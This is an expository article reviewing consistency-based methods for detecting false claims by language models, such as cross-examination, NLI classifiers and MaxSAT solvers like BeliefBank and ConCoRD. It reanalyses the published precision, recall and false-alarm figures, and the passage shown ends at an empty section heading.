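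Reasoning before answering may help a model answer difficult implied questions correctly. On CREAK, a collection of true-or-false claims about people, places and things, GPT-3 was 64.8% accurate when it wrote out its reasoning and 60.3% when it didn't. In an implication check, more accurate answers should contradict false claims more often and true claims less often. But a model that can see its original claim while reasoning could also notice that an answer would contradict it and choose a different one. The CREAK figures don't measure the size of this effect.

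### Recognising a conflict

The simplest detector compares the model's answer with the expected one. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, test several kinds of consistency this way. For chains of inference, they count a conflict only if the model was right about both earlier steps, since otherwise they would overestimate inconsistency. An implication check can't use that condition, because nobody knows yet which answers are right, so it has to require instead that the model affirmed the earlier steps.

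Exact comparison can fail when an answer has several names. Cohen and colleagues faced this problem when they checked claims against reference answers. Their software accepted a claim as true if it contained the reference answer or a listed alias, such as "FC Tottenham" for "Tottenham Hotspur". The researchers then read every claim the software had marked wrong and corrected its mistakes.

A *natural language inference* classifier estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither, so it can compare answers that are worded differently. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) use one in ConCoRD, a system described in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*. A small language model first turns each question-answer pair into a statement, such as "Oosthuizen is American". The classifier then compares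 pairs of statements, and the system ignores any relation that the classifier predicts with low confidence. The researchers tried three classifiers on three kinds of question, and none was best for every kind.

A classifier may also use facts that the examinee never affirmed. Given "Oosthuizen is American" and "Oosthuizen played for the International Team in the Presidents Cup", it might report a contradiction because it has learned that Americans can't play for that team. If the examinee never affirmed that rule, its answers contradict only the classifier's knowledge, not each other.

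The remaining option is to give all the answers to a language model and ask whether they can be true together. This model can handle any wording and any number of statements, but it can also bring in its own knowledge, and it makes mistakes.

### Conflicts that need three statements

Comparing statements in pairs also misses conflicts that appear only when three statements are considered together, as in the flat-earth example. A claim, a bridging fact and a denied consequence usually conflict in this way. Song and colleagues give the example of a train: it comes at eight or at nine, it doesn't come at eight, and it doesn't come at nine.

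To measure how much this matters, the researchers built two collections of consistent and inconsistent sets. Set-LConVQA has short questions and answers about objects, and every inconsistent set contains two answers that directly contradict each other, such as that a desk is brown and that it is pink. Set-SNLI has sentences arranged according to rules of logic, and some of its inconsistent sets contain no contradictory pair. Sets average about 3.4 or 3.5 statements, and the researchers also merged up to four sets to make longer ones.

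They then asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, to judge the sets. In one version, the judge received two statements at a time, and a set counted as inconsistent if any pair was contradictory. In the other, it received the whole set at once. The table shows macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies consistent and inconsistent sets. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that labels every set inconsistent scores 0.416.

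| Judge | Set-LConVQA, pairs | Set-LConVQA, whole set | Set-SNLI, pairs | Set-SNLI, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.584 | 0.919 | 0.533 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason | 0.566 | 0.926 | 0.493 | 0.710 |
| o3-mini | 0.780 | 0.964 | 0.588 | 0.918 |
| o3-mini, told to reason | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.655 | 0.919 |

Judging whole sets was better in every case. Telling the judge to reason made almost no difference when it was given the whole set. Because o3-mini reasons before it answers even when it isn't told to, its two rows don't compare reasoning with no reasoning.

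False alarms probably explain the poor pairwise scores on Set-LConVQA, since the researchers note that the pairwise method tends to call sets inconsistent. Missed three-way conflicts can't explain the scores, because every inconsistent set there contains a contradictory pair. Four merged sets together contain about 14 statements, or 91 pairs. If a judge wrongly reported a contradiction in 1% of pairs, and its mistakes were independent, it would reject about 60% of consistent sets of that size.

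A judge that sees the whole set can still have this problem. On Set-SNLI, GPT-4o correctly accepted 74% of the basic consistent sets but only 29% of the sets made by merging four of them. o3-mini accepted 98.5% and 92%, respectively. A long examination can therefore lead a weak judge to reject a claim even when all the answers are consistent.

Judges may also do worse on a model's real answers than on constructed sets. When GPT-4o judged its own answers to the cause-and-effect questions, it caught 39.2% of the inconsistent groups and wrongly flagged 20.4% of the consistent ones. The researchers' detector, a much smaller model trained on sets like those in their two collections, caught 54.8% and wrongly flagged 18.1%. On the types of set it had learned from, this detector scored 0.987 (Set-LConVQA) and 0.981 (Set-SNLI). But a version trained only on Set-LConVQA scored 0.432 on Set-SNLI, about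 the same as labeling every set inconsistent.

### Counting conflicts or asking the examiner

The strictest rule is to reject a claim after a single conflict. This catches more false claims as the number of questions grows, but each added question can also cause a false alarm. Requiring two or more conflicts reduces that risk.

The table uses the figures from the earlier example, in which each question produces a conflict 50% of the time if the claim is false and 5% of the time if it is true. It assumes that conflicts occur independently.

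| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, reject on a conflict | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Five questions, reject on any conflict | 96.9% | 22.6% | 4.3 |
| Five questions, reject on two or more | 81.3% | 2.3% | 36 |
| Five questions, reject on three or more | 50% | 0.1% | about 430 |

With five questions, rejecting an answer over any single conflict makes a rejection weaker evidence of an error than it is with one question. Rejecting only when there are at least two conflicts gives higher recall and a lower false-alarm rate than asking a single question.

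Real conflicts are unlikely to be independent, so the last two rows are too optimistic. For example, all five questions might rely on the bridging fact that Oosthuizen won the 2010 Open. If the model gets the winner wrong but agrees when the examiner suggests Oosthuizen, that one error could cause five conflicts. A threshold works better when the questions use different bridging facts.

Song and colleagues found some support for tolerating conflicts. They trained classifiers to compare pairs of statements, then varied the share of pairs that could conflict before a set counted as inconsistent. The classifiers did best when the limit was roughly 20% to 40%, which suggests that many of the conflicts the classifiers flagged were mistakes. The best limit for an implication check could be quite different, since it depends on the questions and the detector.

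In Cohen and colleagues' method, the examiner must call the claim correct or incorrect after its last question, and anything else counts as a rejection. An examiner can distinguish a serious contradiction from a difference in wording, which a count of contradictions can't do. However, it may also rely on what it learned in training. An examiner that has learned that Oosthuizen is South African might reject the claim even if the examinee's answers are consistent. That verdict would be right, but it wouldn't come from the implication check. If the examiner and examinee are the same model, they may also share the same mistake.

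### Weighing the answers against each other

None of these rules specifies how to use the model's confidence in each answer. A solver can account for it by giving each answer a weight, the penalty for dropping that answer, and then finding the way to make the remaining answers consistent with the lowest total penalty. This is a *weighted maximum satisfiability* (weighted MaxSAT) problem, which standard software can solve.

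Suppose a model affirms three statements:

- Oosthuizen is American (weight 0.6).
- Americans cannot play for the International Team in the Presidents Cup (0.9).
- Oosthuizen played for the International Team (0.9).

They can't all be true, so the solver has to drop at least one. Dropping more would only add to the penalty. The table shows the penalty for dropping each one, first with these weights and then with a higher confidence assigned to the model's claim.

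| Statement dropped | Cost if the claim has weight 0.6 | Cost if the claim has weight 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Oosthuizen is American | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Americans cannot play for the International Team | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Oosthuizen played for the International Team | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the first set of weights, the solver correctly drops the claim. With the second, it keeps the claim and drops one of the other two statements, both of which are true. The three answers contradict each other in the same way in both cases, and only the model's confidence differs, so whether the verdict is correct depends on the weights.

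Asking more questions can correct this. Suppose the model also outputs, with weight 0.9 each, that Oosthuizen won the 2010 Open and that no American won it. To keep the claim, the solver would have to drop a statement from each conflict, with a total weight of 1.8. Dropping the claim resolves both conflicts and removes a weight of only 0.95, so the solver drops it. But the solver can also drop a true claim with a weight of 0.95 if it conflicts with four mistaken answers weighted 0.3 each, because their total weight is 1.2.

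### BeliefBank

BeliefBank applied this idea to a growing collection of Macaw's answers. Kassner and colleagues weighted each answer by Macaw's confidence in it, multiplied by a factor that balanced the answers' weights against those of the rules. For example, breaking the rule that a dog has a tail might carry a penalty of 0.8, since the rule has exceptions. After each batch of questions, the Z3 solver looked for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty, and the system updated its stored answers.

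The rules came from outside Macaw. The researchers took facts such as "dogs have tails" from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and removed incorrect ones by hand. They added rules for categories that exclude each other, such as birds and fish, for a total of 2,612 rules. They also added weaker rules in the other direction, for example that anything with a tail is a dog, a cat or another animal on a list. Without these weaker rules, the solver could satisfy every rule by marking all the statements false.

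The test used 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, in ten batches. The system could also use the reminders described earlier, which add three stored answers to Macaw's input. F1 here combines the share of true statements that the system affirms with the share of its affirmed statements that are true. Consistency is the percentage of applicable rules that the answers satisfy.

| System after the last batch | F1 | Consistency |
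|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Random reminders about the same animal or plant | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Relevant reminders | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Relevant reminders and solver | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver helped more as answers accumulated. F1 with the solver rose from 72.3 after the first batch to 85.8 after the last. Reminders also worked better when the system corrected its stored answers along the way. F1 was only 74.5 when Macaw answered every question first and then answered them all again with reminders from its uncorrected answers.

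Extra answers can help the solver correct an error, but they can also cause one. Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Dropping "plant" would have clashed with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver dropped "vertebrate". Macaw also correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. But it had answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linked these traits to being a cat. Together, these rules outweighed the correct answer, so the solver marked "a rat is a cat" as true.

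The improvement in F1 probably overstates what a solver could do elsewhere. The researchers labelled some statements by hand and derived the other labels from the rules. The solver enforced the same rules, which partly steered its answers towards those labels. Also, most of Macaw's mistakes were false statements that it had affirmed, the kind of error that rules about exclusive categories catch most easily.

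These results don't give a likelihood ratio for rejections either, because F1 covers all the system's answers, including the many that the solver never changed. Judging the solver as an implication check would require separate counts of the false and true claims it dropped.

### Later systems and where their rules come from

BeliefBank needed rules that somebody had checked, which limited it to subjects such as animals and plants. Later systems tried to get the rules automatically.

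ConCoRD gets them from its natural language inference classifier, and it can also consider several possible answers to each question. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, a model's most likely answer is Tbilisi for both Afghanistan's capital and Georgia's. The classifier labels the two answers contradictory, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul, the model's second choice. A solver could similarly replace "American" with "South African" if the model had given both as possible answers.

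ConCoRD also handles confidence differently. BeliefBank adds confidences, so two answers at 50% outweigh one at 90%, even though 50% confidence in a yes-or-no answer is no better than a coin toss. ConCoRD multiplies odds instead. An answer at 50% has odds of 1, so overturning it carries no penalty, while an answer at 90% has odds of 9. The verdicts in the Oosthuizen example stay the same. The claim is rejected at a confidence of 0.6, where its odds are 1.5, and accepted at 0.95, where its odds are 19.

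The researchers also noticed that a claim with many consequences risks being rejected because of a few mistaken denials, much as a true answer did in the rat example. They reduced this risk by favouring solutions in which a claim and its consequence are both true, which consistently improved results.

On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 of a large version of Macaw from 83.1 to 91.4. The setup differed from the original study's, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable. With the hand-checked rules instead of the classifier's, F1 was only 86.2. The researchers suggest that detecting relations and filtering out the doubtful ones may help, instead of applying every rule rigidly. Gains were smaller on questions about pictures, where accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6% for one model and from 78.4% to 80.4% for another.

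The maieutic system of Jung and colleagues takes its name from Socrates' way of drawing out what people already think. GPT-3 supplies the related statements itself. Given the claim that Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*, for instance, it might explain that this is false because he is a character in *Star Trek*. The weight of an explanation depends on how differently GPT-3 treats it and its negation:

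weight = (p − q) ÷ (p + q)

Here *p* is the probability that GPT-3 assigns to "true" for the explanation, and *q* is the probability it assigns to "true" for the negation. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, the weight is 0.8. If both are 0.9, the weight is zero, so an answer that comes only from a tendency to answer "true" has no influence.

A classifier then finds implications and contradictions among the statements, and a solver chooses the best combination, including a verdict on the original claim. The system was 85.2% accurate on CREAK, compared with 75.4% for the best competing way of prompting GPT-3. Replacing the classifier with a measure based on GPT-3's own probabilities lowered accuracy on Com2Sense from 72.5% to 65.6%.

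*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that gets both the statements and the rules from a single language model. In one example, the model labels as true both that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do, with higher confidence for spiders. When REFLEX prompts it for reasons, the model generates the statements that a giraffe is a mammal and that mammals give live birth. REFLEX then prompts the model to judge whether each statement is true and whether together they imply the conclusion. It repeats the process to get reasons for those reasons, and adds the negation of each statement. The resulting network has more than 350 statements per question on average. In this example, the solver drops the claim about spiders.

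Across three collections of questions, REFLEX made the answers 8 to 11 percentage points more consistent, but overall accuracy stayed about the same. BeliefBank, ConCoRD and the maieutic system, which all had rules or relations from another source, improved accuracy. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed. A plausible explanation is that outside rules can add information the model lacks, while a model's own rules may contain the same errors as its answers. If they do, making the rules and answers agree is as likely to spread an error as to remove it.

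All four systems used models from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Setting the weights is still a problem. Some commercial models don't expose the probabilities behind their answers, so an examiner may have to ask the model how confident it is or count how often it repeats an answer. Belief tree propagation, a later method, replaces the solver's all-or-nothing choices with probabilities, but it also needs an initial estimate of how much to trust each answer.

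## How often implication questions caught false claims in the cross-examination study

When Cohen and colleagues ran each examination three times and took the majority verdict, the check rejected between 71% and 84% of false claims, depending on the models and the source of the questions. They counted rejected false claims separately from rejected true ones. The scores for BeliefBank and its successors, which used conflicts to correct a model's answers, don't make this distinction.

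Those figures are for whole examinations, not for implied questions alone.

### How an examination ran

The examiner received the claim and wrote an opening set of questions. The researchers passed these to the examinee, returned the answers to the examiner, and repeated the exchange if the examiner wrote follow-up questions. The examiner wrote six or seven questions on average before it gave a verdict.

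As an examiner, GPT-3 received an adversarial prompt with instructions to imagine proving the claim wrong. ChatGPT's instructions were instead to verify the claim by gathering background information, and to keep asking questions until it was sure. ChatGPT generally did better, but it is hard to credit this to the model alone because the prompts differed.

Neither prompt mentions implications or contradictions, and the final prompt is about whether the claim is correct, not whether the examinee contradicted itself.

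### The claims and the models

The researchers drew 1,000 questions at random from each of four collections with known answers: LAMA, PopQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which has queries from real users. They had the examinee phrase each answer as a claim, then removed claims that were ambiguous or unclear.

In the study's three pairings, GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) examined itself, ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) examined itself, and ChatGPT examined LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta. LLaMA did not work well as an examiner, possibly because it was worse at following instructions.

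The figures below may be a poor guide to current models, because all three models tested are old and a search found no replications on models from 2025 or 2026. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024, so nobody can repeat the GPT-3 experiments exactly. Later comparisons of error detectors do include Cohen and colleagues' method, but on other datasets, such as HotpotQA. The most similar later paper, *Cross-Examiner*, tests whether a model's explanations are consistent, not whether its claims are true.

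### Recall and precision

The researchers compared cross-examination with four simpler methods:

- **"Are you sure?"** asks the model, right after its claim, whether it is sure, and allows only yes or no.
- **"I don't know"** tells the model to give that answer if it is unsure, and counts it as a rejection.
- **"I don't know" with examples** adds sample questions to the prompt, some with their correct answers and some, which the model had previously got wrong, labelled "Don't know".
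- **Confidence** multiplies the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, and rejects the claim if the product falls below a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on training data.

Here are the results for GPT-3, with precision before the slash and recall after it, in percent.

| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
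| "Are you sure?" | 74.8 / 17.9 | 80.3 / 19.8 | 74.9 / 20.7 | 74.6 / 22.7 |
| "I don't know" | 43.0 / 42.1 | 47.9 / 45.7 | 60.9 / 45.3 | 52.1 / 37.6 |
| "I don't know" with examples | 71.5 / 46.3 | 70.6 / 49.7 | 70.0 / 57.6 | 76.9 / 37.7 |
| Confidence | 38.6 / 85.8 | 39.6 / 84.4 | 56.2 / 72.7 | 60.8 / 69.7 |
| One cross-examination | 78.8 / 69.9 | 81.6 / 64.6 | 70.5 / 66.6 | 75.5 / 69.1 |
| Majority of three | 80.7 / 77.9 | 83.1 / 72.1 | 79.3 / 76.8 | 82.2 / 71.4 |

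The simpler methods either missed most false claims or rejected many true ones. Cross-examination did reasonably well on both counts. It also had the best F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) in every pairing and every collection.

According to the paper's summary, cross-examination finds over 70% of false claims with precision above 80%. This is nearly right for the majority verdicts, where all 12 combinations of pairing and collection have recall above 70% and 11 have precision above 80%. A single examination exceeds both thresholds in only five of the 12. The majority verdicts require about three times as many questions, roughly 20 per claim.

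Two F1 scores in the published tables don't match the precision and recall listed with them. For single examinations of ChatGPT on Natural Questions, the tables list a precision of 74.5%, a recall of 74.9% and an F1 of 77.7. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it can't be higher than both, and at least one of these figures is wrong. For "Are you sure?" with ChatGPT on PopQA, the listed F1 is 63.9, but the listed precision and recall give 49.1. Neither mistake changes which method performs best.

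The "Are you sure?" baseline was also weaker than it needed to be, because the model had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo detected only 21.9% of the false sentences in a different collection when it answered directly, but 58.2% when it reasoned first, with slightly lower precision. Its recall was above 80% for geography and companies and below 40% for people and entertainment. The two studies used different data, so 58.2% can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's recall of 71% to 77% in single cross-examinations. Still, some of the advantage of cross-examination may come from letting the model reason, which doesn't require implication questions.

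### What the verdicts rested on

Sometimes the examiner didn't answer "correct" or "incorrect" when asked for its conclusion. This happened in 14.8% of examinations when ChatGPT examined itself, 9.1% when GPT-3 did, and 10.3% when ChatGPT examined LLaMA. The researchers counted all of these as rejections.

The precision and recall figures imply that ChatGPT rejected about 33% of its own claims in single examinations, averaged over the four collections. If the 14.8% refers to the same examinations, nearly half of those rejections were cases where the examiner reached no verdict. The share would be about a quarter for GPT-3 and a fifth for LLaMA's claims. An examiner may fail to decide because the answers look suspicious, so these rejections could still be informative, but the paper doesn't report how many of these claims were false.

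Even a clear verdict may not be based on the answers. Cohen and colleagues note that further analysis is needed to establish whether the examiner uses the examination in its decision. One test would be to show the examiner the claim and ask for a verdict without any questioning. None of the baselines does this. "Are you sure?" comes closest, but it asks the model that has just made the claim.

Two of the published transcripts show how loosely the examiner's verdict can be connected to the inconsistencies in ChatGPT's answers. In one, ChatGPT claimed that the Irish songwriter Ben Findon wrote "I'm in the Mood for Dancing". During the examination it described Findon as British and named two co-writers. The examiner rejected the claim because of the co-writers, without mentioning the nationality. In the other, ChatGPT claimed that "the producer" of the film *Precious* was Lee Daniels and then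 listed six producers, but the examiner accepted the claim.

The right label for the Findon claim wasn't obvious. The May 2023 preprint calls it correct, which would make the rejection a false alarm. The version published that December calls it only partly correct and labels it incorrect, so the rejection counts as a success.

### Falsehoods made to order

The researchers also ran the usual cross-examination on false claims they had asked the models to make, such as the one about Oosthuizen. GPT-3 and ChatGPT each produced a set of these claims for every dataset. The table compares the share of these claims that the majority verdict rejected with the share of the models' ordinary mistakes that it rejected (its recall).

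| Model and collection | Deliberate falsehoods rejected (%) | Ordinary false claims rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, LAMA | 75.8 | 77.9 |
| GPT-3, TriviaQA | 98.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-3, Natural Questions | 92.0 | 76.8 |
| GPT-3, PopQA | 88.0 | 71.4 |
| ChatGPT, LAMA | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 98.6 | 80.8 |
| ChatGPT, Natural Questions | 94.2 | 76.1 |
| ChatGPT, PopQA | 93.9 | 84.0 |

Except with GPT-3 on LAMA, the deliberate falsehoods were easier to catch than ordinary mistakes. This is what one would expect, because a model that gives a wrong answer on request can often produce the right one in response to the examiner's questions, which it often can't do after an ordinary mistake. Some of the falsehoods were also absurd, such as the claims that Apple developed Windows and that Fontenay is in Antarctica.

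The set contains no true claims, so it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. Some of its labels are also wrong. One of the published falsehoods is "Red Velvet is a type of cake", which is true of the cake. The correct claim listed beside it is "Red Velvet is a genre of music", which is false whether Red Velvet means the cake or the South Korean pop group.

### Whether implied questions made the difference

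The evidence on implied questions comes from 96 examinations that the researchers read, 48 by GPT-3 and 48 by ChatGPT. For each model, they picked 24 correct and 24 incorrect examinations. Implied questions appeared in 70% of GPT-3's "correct detections" and 87.5% of ChatGPT's.

These figures give the share of successful examinations that included an implied question. They don't measure how often implied questions led to a success, and the paper gives no matching figure for failed examinations. If 87.5% of ChatGPT's failed examinations also included an implied question, there would be no sign that the questions helped. That is quite possible, since an examiner that asks seven questions will often include one that follows from the claim.

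ChatGPT also often asked questions that broke a claim into steps. To test whether Edmund is the second oldest of the four children in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, for example, the examiner asked for their birth order and ages, and then for the second name on the list. The researchers found such questions in 70% of ChatGPT's correct detections and about 75% of all its examinations, so they were no more common in correct detections than in its examinations overall. Cohen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have outperformed GPT-3 because it asked more logical questions, but these figures give that idea little support.

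The samples are also small. If each percentage is based on 24 examinations, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 51% to 85% for GPT-3 and 69% to 96% for ChatGPT. These intervals overlap so much that the two models may have used implied questions equally often.

The true number of correct detections may be lower than 24, because the paper doesn't define the term. It could mean every examination that reached the right verdict, or only those that rejected a false claim. The figures for GPT-3 suggest the narrower meaning. GPT-3 broke claims into steps in about 10% of its 48 examinations, or roughly five, but in 33% of its correct detections, which would be eight if there were 24. Both percentages can be right only if there were about 15 correct detections or fewer. With 15, the interval for GPT-3 widens to about 45% to 87%.

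Examinations usually included several types of question, so when one with an implied question caught a false claim, another type of question may have been responsible. Some successful examinations had no useful implied question. In an example from the preprint by Cohen and colleagues, GPT-3 claimed that the Croatian composer Igor Stravinsky was born in Zagreb. The examiner asked where Stravinsky was born, and GPT-3 answered Oranienbaum, in Russia. This exposed the error, but the question only asked for the birthplace again. The examiner also asked about the nationality of Stravinsky's parents, which the claim does not determine.

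The paper's example of an implied question is weak. The claim is that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, and the question is "Is Ben Affleck known for directing any movies?" Affleck also directed *Gone Baby Gone* and *Argo*, so a well-informed model would answer yes even if someone else had directed *The Town*. The question could expose an error only if the model had named somebody who isn't known as a director, such as Affleck's co-star Jeremy Renner. A better question would be whether the director of *The Town* also acted in it. Affleck starred in the film, so if he directed it, the answer must be yes.

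The study has no experiment that measures the contribution of implied questions. That would require examining the same claims twice, once with implied questions only and once with paraphrases only, and comparing recall and false-alarm rates.

### Wrong answers during the examination

The researchers also noted how often the examinee gave at least one wrong answer to the examiner's questions.

| Examinations in the sample | Share with a wrong answer |
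|---|---|
| True claims | about 14% |
| True claims that the examiner rejected | 45% |
| False claims that the examiner rejected | about 50% |
| False claims that the examiner accepted | about 80% |

Wrong answers were much more common when the claim was false, and most common when the false claim passed cross-examination. Cohen and colleagues suggest that these claims may have passed because they were coherent errors.

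Their example of a failed examination doesn't quite fit that explanation. ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, or corners, when it has six. Under examination it correctly said that an octahedron has eight faces and 12 edges, but it repeated that there were eight vertices and added that three edges meet at each one. The examiner accepted the claim.

These answers do conflict. By Euler's theorem, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2 for any convex solid with flat faces. ChatGPT's numbers give 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. The examiner had asked for all three numbers but missed the contradiction. Doing this calculation would have caught the error without better questions.

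A wrong answer can also contradict a true claim. In another transcript from the preprint by Cohen and colleagues, GPT-3 correctly claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003, but named Sporting CP when asked which club he joined that year. When the examiner asked for proof, GPT-3 answered that Sporting had released official documents confirming the transfer.

But wrong answers can't explain most of the false alarms in the sample, because only 45% of the rejected true claims came with one. In the other 55%, the examiner had no real conflict to find, since a true claim can't contradict true answers. It must have misjudged the answers, relied on something else, or failed to reach a verdict. The number of cases is small, but it suggests that a better way of recognising conflicts would remove some false alarms without changing the questions.

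### Whether follow-up questions helped

The paper reports that removing the follow-up questions caused a large drop in performance. For example, GPT-3's F1 on Natural Questions fell from 78.0 to 68.3. The 78.0 score comes from the majority of three examinations, while a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5.

| GPT-3's F1 | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
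| One examination without follow-ups | 73.7 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| One examination with follow-ups | 74.1 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 72.2 |
| Majority of three with follow-ups | 79.3 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 76.4 |

The fair comparison is between the top two rows. The paper doesn't explicitly label the version without follow-ups as a single examination, but the three runs behind a majority verdict differed only because the researchers sampled new follow-up questions each time. Without follow-ups, all three runs should give the same verdict.

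Compared with a single examination, follow-ups raised GPT-3's F1 by 0.2 to 1.0 points on three collections and by 3.9 points on PopQA. They raised precision by 2.4 to 4.6 points. The paper also states that removing the follow-ups lowered recall, but in this comparison removing them raised recall slightly on every collection except PopQA.

For the other two pairings, follow-up questions increased both precision and recall in nearly every case, and raised F1 by about one to three points. Taking a majority of three examinations raised F1 by more than this in all three pairings, usually by four to six points. So most of the gain that the paper attributes to follow-up questions came from repeating the examination.

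### False alarms and likelihood ratios

Precision and recall don't directly show how often the check rejects a true claim, but the share of claims that were false makes it possible to work this out. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

false-alarm rate = recall × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision)

GPT-3 answered 43.9% of PopQA questions correctly, so 56.1% of its claims were false. The examiner had a precision of 82.2% and a recall of 71.4%, so its false-alarm rate, the share of true claims it rejected, was 0.714 × (0.561 ÷ 0.439) × (0.178 ÷ 0.822), or 19.8%. An appendix reports the matching figure, that the examiner accepted 80.2% of true claims. The examiner was therefore 3.6 times as likely to reject a false claim as a true one (a likelihood ratio of 0.714 ÷ 0.198).

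The same calculation for all the majority verdicts gives the last two columns of this table. Every column except the likelihood ratio is in percent.

| Examinee and collection | Base rate | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, LAMA | 19.1 | 75.8 | 86.6 | 2.8 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 22.8 | 80.8 | 84.5 | 4.4 | 18 |
| ChatGPT, Natural Questions | 46.7 | 76.1 | 82.3 | 14.3 | 5.3 |
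| ChatGPT, PopQA | 54.4 | 84.0 | 87.0 | 15.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-3, LAMA | 20.2 | 77.9 | 80.7 | 4.7 | 16.5 |
| GPT-3, TriviaQA | 25.8 | 72.1 | 83.1 | 5.1 | 14 |
| GPT-3, Natural Questions | 49.9 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 20.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3, PopQA | 56.1 | 71.4 | 82.2 | 19.8 | 3.6 |
| LLaMA, LAMA | 46.1 | 73.9 | 82.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 51.6 | 76.8 | 80.3 | 20.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaMA, Natural Questions | 66.2 | 74.2 | 83.7 | 28.3 | 2.6 |
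| LLaMA, PopQA | 75.1 | 77.4 | 88.3 | 30.9 | 2.5 |

Seven of these eight false-alarm rates for ChatGPT and GPT-3 match the appendix. For ChatGPT on Natural Questions, the appendix gives 11.6% instead of 14.3%, which would make the likelihood ratio 6.6.

Precision barely changes from row to row of the table, but the likelihood ratio varies by a factor of ten. LLaMA on PopQA has the highest precision, 88.3%, and the lowest likelihood ratio. Of LLaMA's claims there, 75.1% were false, so an examiner that rejected every claim would have had a precision of 75.1%. ChatGPT's precision on LAMA was slightly lower, but only a fifth of its claims there were false, so the check separated false claims from true ones far better.

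The differences are too large to be due to chance. With 1,000 claims in each collection, the 95% interval for GPT-3's likelihood ratio is about 12 to 23 on LAMA and 3.0 to 4.4 on PopQA. Recall is similar on both, so the difference comes from the false-alarm rate, which tends to be higher where the model makes more mistakes, much as Habibzadeh reported for medical tests. This is probably because a model with little information about a subject answers the examiner's questions poorly even when its original claim is right.

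LLaMA's results fit this explanation. ChatGPT rejected 31% of LLaMA's true claims on PopQA, compared with 15% of its own. Such a gap would be surprising if ChatGPT had judged the claims from memory, since the facts a small model gets right are mostly well known. ChatGPT also left fewer examinations undecided when it examined LLaMA than when it examined itself. So its verdicts probably depended, at least in part, on LLaMA's answers.

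The researchers also gave GPT-3 three retrieved Wikipedia passages for each question from Natural Questions, which raised its accuracy from 50.1% to 66.4%. Cross-examination of the new claims had a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 75.7%, implying a false-alarm rate of about 5.5% and a likelihood ratio of about 14. The majority verdict without the passages had a false-alarm rate of 20.0% and a likelihood ratio of 3.8. The check was much more reliable when the examinee had better information, but with Wikipedia available it no longer tested the examinee purely against its own memory.

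The "Are you sure?" baseline also looks better when measured by likelihood ratio. When GPT-3 answered that it wasn't sure of a LAMA claim, the likelihood ratio was about 12, not far below the 16.5 for cross-examination. But it gave that answer for only 17.9% of its false claims. On easy questions, then, cross-examination mainly caught more errors, and each rejection was only somewhat stronger evidence of an error than a "not sure" answer.

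### If only 5% of claims are false

In every part of the study, at least 19% of the claims were false, and often more than half were. A more accurate model or easier questions would produce far fewer errors to find.

If only 50 out of 1,000 claims were false, and the check performed as it did for GPT-3 on PopQA, it would catch about 36 of the false claims but also reject about 188 (19.8%) of the 950 true ones. Only 16% of the 224 rejected claims would be false, compared with a precision of 82% in the study.

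With the rates from LAMA, it would catch about 39 false claims and reject about 45 true ones, for a precision of 47%. This may be the more realistic of the two estimates, since the false-alarm rate was lower in the study where errors were rarer. More than half of the rejected claims would still be true, and someone would have to look them up to find out which.

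## How consistency-based detectors compare with other ways of finding errors

An implication check takes several extra calls to the model for every claim, so it is worth running only if it finds errors that methods needing less computation miss. Cohen and colleagues compared cross-examination with asking the model "Are you sure?" and with three other simple methods. Later studies of related checks include comparisons with some stronger methods.

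Token probability, which Cohen and colleagues used as their confidence baseline, requires no extra calls to the model but works only where the model's owner supplies the probabilities. Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. It requires one short extra question and tends to be too high.

SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 repeated-sampling method, scores a sentence by how many of the model's other sampled answers fail to support it. The semantic entropy method also samples several answers, but groups the ones that mean the same thing. If the answers spread over many groups, the entropy is high and the model is probably guessing.

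Several of the studies report *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector scores a random false claim as more likely to be false than a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For a detector that only accepts or rejects, AUROC is the average of its recall and the share of true claims it accepts. Unlike precision, AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate.

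### Rewording the answer

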